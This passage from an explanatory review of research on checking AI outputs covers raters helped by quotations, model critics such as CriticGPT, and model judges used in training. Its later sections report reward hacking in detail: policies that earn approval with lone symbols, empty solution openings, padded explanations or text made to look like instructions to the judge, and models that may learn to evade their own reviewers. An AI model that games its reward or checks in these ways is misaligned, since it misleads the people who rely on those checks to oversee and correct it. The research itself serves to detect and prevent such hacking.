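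The quotations seem to have mattered more than the search results, which alone gave an accuracy of 68.7%. Showing only a verdict and a confidence score also led people to follow the assistant when it was wrong. Another group saw one full set of reasoning and evidence for the sentence being accurate and another for it being inaccurate. These raters didn't over-rely on the assistant, but their accuracy was only 64.9%, perhaps because they had twice as much text to read as any other group.

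All the groups with assistance had read warnings that it could be misleading, but people still followed wrong verdicts. They also did so in some additional groups that Jain and colleagues offered a bonus for accuracy. The figures combine false acceptances and false rejections, so they measure how far people relied on the assistant but not how many inaccurate sentences they accepted.

The benefit of quotations disappeared as raters gained experience. In a later round with the same pool of people, unassisted raters judged 82.7% of the full set of sentences correctly, up from 75.1% in the first round. On the 280 difficult sentences, search results and quotations no longer made a significant difference to accuracy, and help that included verdicts and confidence scores made raters less accurate. The raters had probably become better at finding evidence themselves.

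Quotations may be most useful when people check only the cases where an AI rater is unsure. Jain and colleagues accepted the AI's verdict when its confidence was high and otherwise used the majority verdict of people who had seen the quotations. This method was right on 91.3% of the full set, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone and 89.3% when the people had no assistance. The figures may be somewhat too high, because the researchers chose the confidence threshold using the same sentences, and some of the people who saw quotations had practised in earlier rounds.

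*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* found a similar difference between sources and explanations. When the AI's answer was wrong, this is how often participants still got the question right:

| What came with the wrong AI answer | Participants who were right |
|---|---|
| Sources only | 31.8% |
| Explanation and sources | 23.1% |
| Neither | 21.8% |
| Explanation only | 17.2% |

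Adding an explanation removed most of the benefit of the sources. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that sources make an answer easier to check, whereas an explanation may only make it feel complete. Even when participants saw sources and no explanation, more than two-thirds of their answers were wrong when the AI was wrong.

Participants also spent significantly longer on questions when they had sources, especially if the AI's answer was wrong, which suggests that they were using the sources to check it. In the main DeepMind comparison, raters completed about 14 ratings an hour across all the groups, or roughly one every four minutes. Each rating covered only a single sentence, so this pace would be slow for a developer who needs tens of thousands of ratings of whole answers.

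### Judges that can search the web or run code

In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) gave model judges tools for checking three kinds of answer. For long factual answers, the tool split the text into claims and searched the web for support for each one. For programs and mathematics, the judge could run code to test the answer. If no tool seemed useful, the system used an ordinary judge.

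GPT-4o judged pairs of factual answers in which one answer contained planted errors. With a simple prompt, it chose the better answer 63% of the time, and adding the tools raised this to 81%. A more detailed prompt, which told the judge to write its own answer first, reached 78% without the tools and 80% with them. Most of the improvement over the simple prompt therefore did not require outside evidence. People who expressed a preference between the two answers chose the better one about 77% of the time.

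Choosing the better of two answers is also easier than deciding whether to accept one, since a judge can pick correctly by noticing that one answer is worse. The results therefore can't be read as false acceptance rates. The tools helped in many but not all of the tests, and they used most of the computing power in the experiments. The fact-checking tool still relied on a language model to interpret what it found, and it didn't separately check whether the web pages were reliable.

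Findeis and colleagues ran only static tests. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives some evidence about how reliable better judges remain during training. In this kind of training, a judge credits the policy for each criterion on a list that its answer meets. The researchers compared the training judge's decisions with those of a stronger reference panel.

With a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, the panel rejected about 39% of newly credited criteria early in training on medical questions, and that share rose by about 25 percentage points by the end. With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 21% on medical questions and between 19% and 28% on science questions, with no upward trend. The stronger judge kept its advantage but still gave some answers credit for criteria they hadn't met. These percentages are shares of the credit given, not of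 all unmet criteria, so they aren't false acceptance rates either.

### Errors outside the check

A check can prevent only the errors it covers. If software rejects every invented quotation, a policy gains nothing by inventing them, but it can still win approval with a genuine quotation taken out of context. Similarly, the programs in the study by Wen and colleagues passed raters' simple tests while failing more thorough ones.

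Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, measured how training exploits such a gap. They used sets of rules that allow or block an action based on ten features, such as the tool and the user's role. A language model had to explain each decision by citing the features that determined it. Because there were only 124,416 possible combinations of feature values, a program could work out exactly which features mattered for each decision.

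The exact checker rewarded explanations that cited the relevant features and no others. A weaker checker rewarded explanations whose cited features were enough to determine the decision. It did not penalize irrelevant features, because adding them to a sufficient list leaves the list sufficient. Raters would make a similar mistake if they checked only whether an answer's sources included enough support and ignored the irrelevant sources.

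The researchers trained a model with 4 billion parameters against each checker for 150 steps. Its explanations started with a true score of 0.731 out of 1. Training with the exact checker raised this to an average of 0.871. Training with the weaker checker lowered it to 0.667, even though that checker gave the explanations 0.940. One explanation from late in training cited eight features when only three decided the case. The explanations didn't become unusually long, so a check on length would have missed the problem.

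Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues tested the weaker checker on prepared explanations whose true scores they knew. It preferred the worse of two explanations about 21% of the time, and its scores tended to be too high. This kind of static test, together with a short pilot run, predicted how training would go wrong. Random mistakes in reading the citations weakened learning but didn't produce the same padding.

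In all ten repeat runs, the weaker checker led to worse explanations than the exact checker, and the difference was more than two standard errors in seven of them. The size of the difference varied, and the task was narrow and had an exact answer, unlike most questions that need human raters. But the experiment shows that a checker can look at real evidence and still reward a policy for explaining its decisions less accurately.

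Raters could catch more errors by reading the text around each quotation and looking for other sources that contradict it. Doing this for every answer would be expensive, so a developer could have a few raters do it for a random sample of the policy's latest answers and compare their verdicts with those of raters who saw only the quotations. If the two groups disagreed more often as training went on, the policy would probably be learning to make errors that raters miss when they see only the quotations.

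## Showing raters a model's critique of the answer

A quotation gives raters something to check, but they still have to notice when it doesn't support the answer. A critique is meant to do this for them. It is a short text in which a model, called the critic, points out a specific flaw. In two OpenAI studies from 2022 and 2024, raters who received critiques found many more flaws. Neither study measured how often these raters accepted wrong answers or rejected right ones overall. In two smaller experiments in which raters picked the better of two outputs, the models' critiques made no clear difference.

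### Critiques of summaries

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained a language model to summarize one aspect of a text and to criticize such summaries. One summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique pointed out that it was set in a video game. The model learned by imitating critiques written by people, without reinforcement learning. It also learned to predict whether people would find a critique helpful.

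In the main experiment, raters listed as many flaws as they could find in a summary of a passage of very roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words. Half worked alone. The others saw up to eight of the model's critiques, with the ones it scored as most helpful at the top, and could click to adopt any of them and then edit it. The summaries came from the model, from a person doing the task honestly, and from the same person deliberately including a flaw that was hard to spot.

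Raters who saw critiques listed about 50% more flaws and took little extra time. Most of the additional flaws were minor, and many were omissions, but raters also found additional serious flaws and inaccuracies. They edited only 15.3% of the critiques they adopted, so they might have just been agreeing with the model. To test this, Saunders and colleagues had the raters' criticisms checked by the people who had written the misleading summaries and knew what was wrong with them.

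| Misleading summaries | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Intended flaw found | 27% | 45% |
| Valid criticisms per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of criticisms that were valid | 73% | 71% |

The share of valid criticisms hardly changed, so raters weren't adopting critiques indiscriminately. But they wrote more criticisms in total, and invalid ones rose from roughly 0.23 to 0.39 per summary. Even with critiques, raters missed the intended flaw more than half the time.

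### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a critic called CriticGPT, based on GPT-4, to review code written by ChatGPT. This time they used reinforcement learning:

1. Contractors edited ChatGPT's code to insert subtle bugs and described each bug as if they had found it in a review. The researchers asked them to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts.
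2. The same contractors compared four critiques of the altered code, three from models and one made from their own descriptions. They rated whether each critique caught the inserted bug, missed other serious problems, invented problems or included nitpicks (trivial complaints), and how good it was overall.
3. The researchers fitted a reward model to the overall ratings and trained the critic against it.

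Inserting the bugs made the critiques easier to judge, because someone who has planted a bug can check whether a critique mentions it. A reviewer of unfamiliar code may not know whether an obscure objection is right. Contractors agreed with each other more about critiques when they had a description of a known bug. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse, although GPT-4 rather than people did that evaluation.

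The researchers then compared CriticGPT with contractors from the group that had helped train ChatGPT. These reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code and took a median of about 50 minutes per review. Other contractors, who didn't know who had written each critique, preferred CriticGPT's more than 80% of the time for code with inserted bugs and 62.8% of the time for code with naturally occurring bugs. CriticGPT also caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the reviewers did. McAleese and colleagues think the reviewers did worse mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, and also because they sometimes didn't know the software libraries involved or the bugs were hard to find.

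The lower preference rate is probably a better guide to ordinary errors, because CriticGPT had trained mostly on inserted bugs. But a rater had already caught each of the natural bugs, so they were easier for people to spot than the errors that raters miss. Neither figure measures accuracy, since people can prefer a critique that is partly wrong.

### Invented bugs and nitpicks

One task was to write a function that would open only files inside a folder called "/safedir". ChatGPT's program checked whether a file's location began with those characters, so it would also open files in a folder with a name like "/safedir-old". CriticGPT caught this security flaw. In the same critique, it objected that the program opened files only for reading, though nobody had asked for a way to write to them. In another published example, at least one of its objections to an encryption program was made up.

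Longer critiques catch more bugs, but they also contain more inventions and nitpicks. CriticGPT's developers could adjust this balance without retraining it. Their software generated 28 critiques of a program and chose the one with the highest value of:

reward model's score + (length bonus × number of passages criticized)

Suppose one critique covers two passages and scores 1.0, while another covers five and scores 0.7. With a length bonus of 0.05 per passage, the totals are 1.10 and 0.95, so the software picks the shorter critique. With a bonus of 0.2, the totals are 1.4 and 1.7, so it picks the longer one. McAleese and colleagues didn't know which bonus would be best for training a model, because finding out would have required collecting separate ratings and training a separate policy for each one.

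They also tested teams in which a contractor started from CriticGPT's comments and could delete, edit or add to them. The results on naturally occurring bugs were as follows.

| Reviewer | Coverage of serious problems | Inventions and nitpicks |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | Lowest | Fewest |
| CriticGPT alone | Higher | Most |
| Person with CriticGPT | About the same as CriticGPT alone | In between |

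Contractors often deleted CriticGPT's comments or kept them unchanged, but they added new ones less often. They removed some of CriticGPT's mistakes but missed others, so their critiques contained more invented problems and nitpicks than those of people working alone. Raters preferred these critiques to those of unaided people 60.4% of the time, about as often as they preferred critiques by CriticGPT alone.

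CriticGPT still made fewer spurious objections than ChatGPT on the same task. OpenAI says this is partly why people preferred CriticGPT's critiques to ChatGPT's 63% of the time on naturally occurring bugs.

### Finding flaws is different from rejecting answers

These results use three different measures, and not all of them show whether critiques reduce false acceptance. The number of flaws raters mention shows how much they notice. The share of wrong outputs they reject shows whether they act on what they notice, and the share of right outputs they reject shows how often a critique turns them against a good answer. A rater can list three small flaws and still approve an answer, or reject an answer because of a flaw that doesn't exist.

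| Experiment | Flaws mentioned | Wrong outputs rejected | Right outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listing flaws in summaries | Measured | Not measured | Not measured |
| Reviewing code with CriticGPT | Measured | Not measured | Not measured |
| Re-rating "flawless" ChatGPT answers | Not measured | Partly measured | Not measured |
| Choosing the correct program from a pair | Not measured | Measured as one choice | Measured as one choice |

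In the summary experiment, critiques made raters harsher. Raters criticized 78% of the model's summaries instead of 54%, and their average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. But Saunders and colleagues had no independent record of which summaries were good, so the change could reflect either real flaws that unaided raters had missed or objections to summaries that were good enough.

The re-rating experiment used ChatGPT answers that a first rater had called flawless, most of them not about code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, people reviewed the answer again with the critique and substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases. In a separate check without critiques, second raters disagreed this strongly only 6% of the time. Critiques probably exposed some false acceptances, but the comparison overstates their effect if the answers CriticGPT flagged were worse to begin with. Some raters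 may also have believed flaws that CriticGPT invented.

The test with pairs of programs is a better measure of whether raters can tell right answers from wrong ones. Contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a difficult programming problem was correct, without running the code. Each mistake meant both accepting a wrong program and rejecting a right one, so being stricter couldn't improve their results. Critiques didn't significantly help. McAleese and colleagues suspect the comparison was unfair to the critic, because ChatGPT had made many attempts to produce each correct solution, while the critic wrote only one critique per program. The test also used an early critic, without the search for better critiques.

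Saunders and colleagues got a similar result when they asked raters to compare summaries. They treated the combined judgment of five unaided people as the correct answer. Critiques written by people significantly improved a single rater's accuracy, but the model's critiques improved it only slightly, and that improvement could have been chance. This suggests that critiques can improve verdicts if they are good enough, and that the 2022 model's weren't. Raters also found the model's critiques helpful considerably less often than those written by people.

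### Flaws a model can recognize but not explain

A critic is only useful to raters if it can put into words what is wrong. Saunders and colleagues tested whether their model could recognize flaws that it couldn't explain. It wrote two answers to the same question, and the researchers chose between them in two ways:

- **By recognition.** The model estimated how likely each answer was to contain a flaw, and the researchers kept the one with the lower estimate.
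- **By explanation.** The model wrote a critique of each answer, a person judged how valid and serious the critique was, and the researchers kept the answer with the less damaging one.

If recognition leads to better choices than explanation, the model has some information about quality that its critiques leave out. This was the case for summaries and a type of logic puzzle, but explanation worked better for addition and multiple-choice reading questions. On summaries, larger models wrote better critiques, but the gap between recognition and explanation stayed about the same size.

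The experiment doesn't show exactly what the model detected. When judging summaries, it may have recognized the writing style of a person whose work usually had flaws, without detecting any particular flaw. It would then have been judging by a cue, with no error to explain. Choosing by explanation also had an advantage, because a person could discard an invalid critique. Saunders and colleagues think this is why it did better on some of the simple tasks.

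When the model had to tell honest summaries from misleading ones without human help, its direct estimate was again more accurate than the score of its best critique. Letting the model write more critiques made that score more accurate, but its accuracy seemed to level off below that of the direct estimate.

McAleese and colleagues found that a critic can also explain flaws that a classifier misses, so the classifier's accuracy isn't an upper limit on what a critic can explain. They trained classifiers to recognize whether someone had inserted a bug in a program. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the bug about 54% of the time.

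Correct verdicts can also come with poor explanations. *RefCritic* (2025) describes critic models trained on examples with correct verdicts. The critics became better at judging whether a solution was right, but their critiques hardly helped another model fix its mistakes. Many critiques reached the right verdict through flawed or superficial reasoning, or located an error without explaining how to correct it. Raters who rely on such a critic may reject wrong answers for bad reasons or, worse, have no way to notice when its verdict is mistaken.

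### When people defer to a critique

A rater who relies too much on a critique can reject a right answer because they believe the critique about a flaw that isn't there, or accept a wrong answer because they assume that anything the critique doesn't mention is fine.

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) shows how critiques direct reviewers' attention. Twenty-nine developers, with an average of 11.4 years' programming experience, did 72 reviews of small programs in which the researchers had planted problems. They did some reviews without help and started others from a GPT-4 review. For the rest, they received reviews that correctly listed every planted problem. The researchers had written these reviews, and GPT-4 had rephrased them.

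Developers kept an average of 89% of the problems that GPT-4 identified. They mostly looked at the parts of the program its review mentioned, whereas developers working alone commented on a much wider range of places. With GPT-4's help, they found more minor problems, but the number of serious problems they found did not increase. They also saved no time, even when the review was complete, because they had to understand each comment and check it against the code.

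The 89% doesn't show how many of those problems were real. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) examined the additional problems that ChatGPT raised in real code changes and found that only about 40% were meaningful. The programs differed, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but a reviewer who kept 89% of a list like that would keep many poor comments.

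*EduPanel* (2026) tested how well experts catch errors planted in an AI system's judgments of teaching videos. The experts could tell right judgments from wrong ones to some extent (a d′ of about 1.1), but they caught only 44% of the planted errors. They also wrongly objected to 10% of the correct judgments. Experts sometimes revised their own ratings after seeing a planted error, and the study classed 17% of those revisions as misdirection.

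People may similarly defer to a model's proposed answers. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), on questions where a model had low confidence, participants saw the two answers it rated most likely. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points when it was wrong. When it was wrong, they adopted an incorrect AI answer more than half the time. The fact-checkers that Jain and colleagues studied also tended to follow an AI's wrong verdicts.

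General scepticism about AI can make people defer to it less. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people corrected an AI system's annotations of tables about emissions. Those with a more negative view of AI changed more annotations, including more that were already correct. They were still more accurate overall because they left fewer errors uncorrected.

Software developers don't always defer to critiques either. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, found that developers adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions made by AI reviewers and 56.5% of those made by people. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026) cites earlier research in which developers left about 60–70% of AI comments unresolved. But a developer who ignores a comment may have checked it and found it wrong, thought it unimportant or not read it. Unlike paid raters, developers may also resist a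 change because they wrote the code or will have to maintain it.

### How well current critics perform

Critics have improved considerably since 2024, at least at reviewing code. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He et al., 2026) tested AI reviewers on 1,000 open-source code changes, each containing a bug that people later confirmed. The reviewers could explore the whole project and run code, which CriticGPT couldn't do, and didn't know that there was a bug. The best one, which used Claude Opus 5, identified the bug in its first five comments 71.9% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier, did so 47.7% of the time.

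The best reviewer scored 79.6% on bugs that people had caught during review and 64.2% on bugs they had discovered only after adding the change to the project. The second group matters more for false acceptance because human reviewers had already let those bugs through. Results were up to 25.5% lower on code from one large company, which couldn't have been in the models' training data. Finding many of the bugs there required knowledge of other parts of the project. Comments in the code and descriptions of what a change did also sometimes misled AI reviewers, and a model trained for approval could learn to write misleading ones.

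Every change in this test contained a bug, so the results can't show how often a reviewer would object to correct code. The score also ignores the other comments on the list, so a reviewer could find the real bug and invent four more without losing credit. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that, in other tests, five language models frequently judged correct programs to be faulty, that more elaborate instructions could make this worse, and that the models' explanations didn't always justify their verdicts.

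Progress on code may not carry over to subjects where nobody can run a test. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026), researchers rated critiques of positions that people had argued for. Model-written critiques were disproportionately weak, while long ones written by the researchers were almost always strong. The raters weren't told who wrote each critique but could often guess, so their opinions of AI writing or of their own may have affected the scores.

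Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe how OpenAI built a successor to CriticGPT for everyday use. They chose to miss some bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a reviewer that wastes their time. They express the expected value of a comment as:

chance it is right × cost it saves − cost of checking it − chance it is wrong × cost of a false alarm

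Suppose a correct comment saves 30 minutes, checking any comment takes 10, and a false alarm wastes another 20. A comment with an 80% chance of being right saves 24 − 10 − 4 = 10 minutes on average. One with a 40% chance loses 10 minutes on average (12 − 10 − 12 = −10), so the reviewer should leave it out. If catching the bug would save days instead of 30 minutes, the same comment would be worth making.

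Developers at OpenAI change their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. This shows that many comments are useful but not how many bugs the reviewer misses. Checking a comment can also take a long time. In a talk, also titled *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz recalled dismissing comments on her own code and realizing they were right only after investigating for an hour. Even experienced engineers hired to evaluate the reviewer found it hard to judge comments on code they hadn't written. She also said people had begun to treat the reviewer's approval as evidence that code was safe.

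Better critics haven't clearly made reviewing more manageable. In a survey of 2,590 people at a large software company, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that those who used AI reviewers more reported no less difficulty keeping up with the volume of code. The survey can't rule out that people who were already struggling turned to AI reviewers for help.

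### What a model would learn from raters with critiques

Raters in both OpenAI studies judged finished outputs. No one then trained a policy on their verdicts to see whether it wrote better summaries or code than one trained on unaided raters' verdicts. Saunders and colleagues called this a possible next step. McAleese and colleagues said it would be the ideal test but was too expensive, so they assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better model. They acknowledged that the assumption could fail if critics gave raters new, consistent biases.

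If raters regularly accepted a flaw that CriticGPT had invented, such as its objection to opening files only for reading, a policy trained on their ratings would learn to allow writing as well, which would make some programs less safe. If the critic often missed a certain kind of bug and raters had stopped looking beyond its comments, they would approve programs with that bug more often than raters working alone would.

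Saunders and colleagues ran a small test of this kind of pressure without training a model. They had their model write several answers and kept the one whose critique a person found least damaging. Choosing from four answers gave better results than choosing from two. Choosing from eight may have been worse than choosing from four, though the data were too noisy to be sure. A decline would suggest that stronger selection had begun to favour answers with flaws the critic couldn't explain.

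In OpenAI's current system, the same underlying model, Codex, both writes and reviews code, which raises the question of whether it is learning to avoid its own checks. Trębacz and colleagues say there is no clean way to measure this, so they instead compare how often authors change their code after the reviewer comments on it. Authors do so after 46% of comments on changes written entirely by Codex and 53% of comments on changes written by people. The researchers consider the reviewer similarly effective on both.

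These percentages would be a poor warning that Codex had learned to write bugs the reviewer misses, because the reviewer wouldn't comment on those bugs and the share of comments that led to a change could stay the same. In a separate test, when the reviewer had less computing time, its performance fell faster on Codex's code than on human code. That could mean that Codex's remaining bugs are harder for the reviewer to find, but the test included only bugs that people had already identified.

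When OpenAI trains models to write code, it uses different automated checks from the reviewer that developers use. These checks can use extra information about the task, and they raise more false alarms because missing a bug matters more in training than annoying a developer. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model trained too hard against such a check could start writing overly cautious or stylized code. Keeping the training check separate from the reviewer makes the two less likely to miss the same bugs, though they may still do so if they are built from similar models. An AI developer could also keep training the critic as the policy changes, so that it learns from the policy's newest mistakes.

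## Closing one loophole in a model judge and watching what training finds next

Making a model judge reject a kind of wrong answer that it used to accept will improve its results in a static test that includes such answers, but in training the policy may move on to something else that the judge still accepts. Lyu and colleagues tested this by blocking single loopholes and repeating the training. Blocking the loophole that a policy had exploited delayed exploitation by only 10 or 20 steps in runs of 300 steps. Other researchers have retrained reward models on known exploits or added to the criteria that judges apply, and new exploits usually followed. A few judges resisted exploitation in training, mostly because they accepted hardly any of the known tricks to begin with.

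### Exposure

The judges in this study compare a policy's answer to a mathematics problem with the correct answer, but responses that contain no answer can still fool many of them. Lyu and colleagues studied 14 families of such responses, including stray symbols, random characters, the opening words of a solution with nothing after them, unsupported claims to be correct, and text made to look like an instruction to the judge.

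A judge's weakness for one of these patterns matters only if the policy produces it, because training can reinforce only what the policy has tried. The researchers therefore combined the two rates:

exposure = how often the policy produces the pattern × how often the judge wrongly accepts it

Multiplying this by the 256 responses that the policy writes at each training step gives the number of rewarded exploits to expect per step. These are the figures from one run, measured before training began:

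| Pattern | Share of the policy's responses | Share the judge accepts | Expected rewards per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lone symbol | 2.46% | 69% | 4.33 |
| An opening phrase with no work after it | 0.66% | 86% | 1.46 |

The policy exploited the symbol first, even though the judge was more likely to accept the opening phrase. The policy produced the symbol almost four times as often as the phrase.

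The policy, a small model with 1.5 billion parameters, almost never produced these patterns naturally. Only 19 of 174,760 responses fell into any of the 14 families. Before reinforcement learning, Lyu and colleagues therefore planted the patterns by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with some replaced by exploits. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and they rotated these shares so that a pattern rare in one version of the policy was common in another. This let them change how often the policy produced a pattern without changing how often the judge accepted it.

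### Which loophole came first

The main experiment had 36 training runs and seven judges. In 24 runs, the researchers trained policies against four judges on hard and easy problems. Another nine runs tested whether the results held for three other judges, and three control runs used a policy with no planted exploits. The judge's verdict was the only reward. A separate program checked the answers, but its results did not affect training. For each pattern, the researchers measured the share of test outputs that used it and were wrong, but that the judge accepted. They counted a pattern as exploited once this share had risen by at least five percentage points at two checks in a row.

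The policy exploited at least one pattern in 12 of the 36 runs. In all 12, the first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. In only six was it the pattern that the judge accepted most often, and in only two was it the one that the policy produced most often. In five runs, it ranked highest on neither measure but had the highest product of the two.

Exposure also predicted fairly well how soon a pattern would take over. A pattern with twice the exposure took over in roughly half as many steps. In the main runs, no pattern that started with fewer than about 1.9 expected rewards per step took over.

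Planted exploits made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples in the main runs, which is far more than a developer would expect to find by accident. In six later runs, Lyu and colleagues planted only two patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose pairs for which exposure and one of its two components gave different predictions and recorded those predictions before training, and the prediction from exposure was correct in all six runs.

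But it predicts only the first exploit. In the run shown in the table, the opening phrase also reached the threshold for exploitation, 10 steps after the symbol, and had replaced the symbol by the end of training. When one exploit appears in most responses in each group, the group's average acceptance rate approaches that exploit's rate. Then only a pattern that the judge accepts more often can earn an above-average reward. A second pattern replaced the first in two more of these six runs, so a policy can change exploits even when nobody has blocked the first one.

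Training can also make a pattern more common for legitimate reasons. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave a judge known biases by adding a bonus for features such as particular words or self-praise. The policy exploited the bias in six of eight settings, starting between steps 68 and 478. Exploitation tended to start sooner when the rewarded feature already appeared more often in good answers than in poor ones, perhaps because training had reinforced the feature along with the good answers. In the other two settings, the policy may have produced the feature too rarely for the bonus to reinforce it.

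### Blocking one pattern at a time

Lyu and colleagues simulated closing a loophole by repeating four of their main runs with a rule that always rejected one chosen pattern. The judge handled everything else as before.

In two runs, they blocked the pattern that the judge had accepted most often in a static test. This didn't change which pattern the policy exploited first, because the policy had been exploiting a different one. A developer who used the static test to choose which loophole to fix would have chosen the wrong one both times.

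In the other two runs, the researchers blocked the pattern that the policy had exploited first. The policy then exploited another pattern, 10 steps later than before in one run and 20 steps later in the other. In one run, the replacement was the pattern with the next-highest exposure, as the researchers had predicted. In the other, their prediction was wrong. The judge accepted the predicted pattern 30% of the time, but it was already accepting 26% of the policy's responses overall, so the pattern did hardly better than an average response and training didn't reinforce it. The policy instead exploited a pattern with slightly lower exposure that the judge accepted about 61% of the time.

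Exposure therefore predicted the first exploit in three of the four runs, while the judge's error rate alone predicted none.

The delays were short, but only two runs tested what happens when the successful exploit is blocked. The policy had also learned 13 other patterns during fine-tuning, so it already had replacements. A policy that had learned only one pattern might take much longer to find another, or never find one.

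### A more accurate judge that was easier to exploit

Huang, Zeng and colleagues had already found in *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) that making a judge more accurate can make it worse to train against. They fine-tuned a small language model to check mathematics answers and tested it on answers that a rule-based program had not marked correct. After fine-tuning, it recognized 62% of the correct answers in this set, up from 49%, and 73% of the answers it accepted were correct, up from 68%.

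They then trained a policy with 7 billion parameters against each version of the judge. After about 450 steps with the fine-tuned judge, the reward rose sharply while GPT-4o's assessment of the same policy fell. The policy had begun to answer with a single symbol or long stretches of gibberish. Nothing similar happened with the original judge. Nobody had planted exploits in this policy, so a policy can discover them on its own.

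Lyu and colleagues tested the same two judges with their own policy. The fine-tuned judge had higher accuracy on ordinary answers, averaged over right and wrong ones.

| | Original judge | Fine-tuned judge |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary answers | 0.933 | 0.979 |
| Accepts a lone symbol | 13% | 63% |
| Accepts an opening phrase with no work | 37% | 61% |
| Runs with exploitation, on hard problems | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

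The accuracy test used the policy's normal answers, which were hardly ever just a symbol or an empty opening, so it gave little information about how the judge would treat such responses. Training made these responses common because the judge accepted them.

Some of the difference between the two judges could come from their prompts rather than from fine-tuning. In both studies, the fine-tuned judge's prompt included the mathematics problem, but in Lyu and colleagues' experiment the original judge's prompt contained only the two answers to compare. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* that leaving out the question makes judges considerably harder to fool. Whatever the cause, the judge with better static accuracy was the riskier one to use.

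### Judges that training didn't exploit

One of Lyu and colleagues' seven judges, a small model called xVerify, accepted each tested pattern on at most 0.4% of problems, and no policy exploited it. It was also more accurate on ordinary answers (0.985) than the fine-tuned judge, so developers don't have to choose between accuracy and robustness. Huang and colleagues trained a policy against a larger version of xVerify, and the rewards it gave stayed within 0.004 of those based on GPT-4o's verdicts. Unlike most of the other judges, xVerify gives its verdict without writing reasoning first. Huang and colleagues think this makes it less susceptible to misleading text in an answer.

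Other judges had serious flaws that training happened not to exploit. One newer judge accepted a lone symbol on 84.7% of problems but almost none of the other patterns. Lyu and colleagues correctly predicted that a policy that rarely produced the symbol wouldn't exploit this flaw, but a different policy might. Huang and colleagues give the same warning about their original judge, which accepted many empty answers in static tests, though their policy never exploited this.

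Researchers can also harden a judge on purpose. Zhao and colleagues began their study after one of their own training runs collapsed. The policy was producing only short openings, which the judge kept rewarding. They labelled the first sentences of 20,000 model-written solutions as wrong answers. These sentences usually announced a plan without carrying it out. They then trained new judges on these examples and 160,000 ordinary ones.

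The researchers tested the judges on ten empty responses that weren't in the training examples, such as punctuation marks and the word "Solution" in several languages. The hardened judges accepted most of them less than 1% of the time, though one judge accepted some symbols on about 5% of the questions in a general reasoning set. Some large general-purpose models accepted the same responses more than half the time. The smaller hardened judge agreed closely with people about ordinary answers, scoring 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, so it had not simply become stricter.

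The judges learned from unfinished openings but also rejected punctuation marks, so hardening a judge against one trick can help it reject related ones. But these error rates come from tests on a fixed list of ten responses, so they don't show what a policy would discover if it trained against a hardened judge for hundreds of steps.

All this evidence comes from mathematics questions with short answers or other questions with a reference answer. Lyu and colleagues trained a single small policy for 300 steps and looked for 14 known patterns. Larger policies may find exploits that don't fit any of the families, including wrong answers that look like serious attempts.

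### Why strictness can make an exploit more valuable

In GRPO, the training algorithm used in these experiments, an accepted response earns more if the judge rejects most of the other responses to the same problem. With eight responses in a group, Lyu and colleagues calculate the advantage of an accepted response as:

advantage = √(7(1 − q) / (8q))

Here q is the share of the group that the judge accepts. If q is 0.6, the advantage is √(2.8 / 4.8), or about 0.76. If q is 0.2, it is √(5.6 / 1.6), or about 1.87. An accepted exploit is therefore reinforced about two and a half times as strongly when q is 0.2 as when it is 0.6.

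In the experiment, q differed because some problems were harder than others. Early in training, exploitable judges accepted about 20% of responses to hard problems and a little over 60% of responses to easy ones. Exploitation occurred only on the hard problems, even though the judges accepted exploits equally often on both. The two sets of problems also came from somewhat different sources, so difficulty may not be the whole explanation.

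By the same formula, making a judge stricter could have a similar effect, although Lyu and colleagues didn't test this. Suppose a developer tells a judge to be careful, and its overall acceptance rate falls from 60% to 20%, but it still accepts one exploit half the time. The exploit's average advantage combines its gains when the judge accepts it with its losses when the judge rejects it.

| Judge | Responses accepted overall | Advantage of an accepted response | Average advantage of the exploit |
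|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 60% | 0.76 | −0.19 |
| Strict | 20% | 1.87 | +0.70 |

Under the lenient judge, the exploit does worse than an average response, so training makes it rarer. The strict judge is no more likely to accept the exploit, but it rejects more of the other responses, so the exploit now does better than average and training makes it more common.

If the stricter judge also became much better at rejecting the exploit, training would suppress the exploit instead. At an acceptance rate of 10%, for example, its average advantage would be about −0.23. Correct answers that the strict judge accepts would also benefit from the larger advantage.

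### Retraining reward models on known exploits

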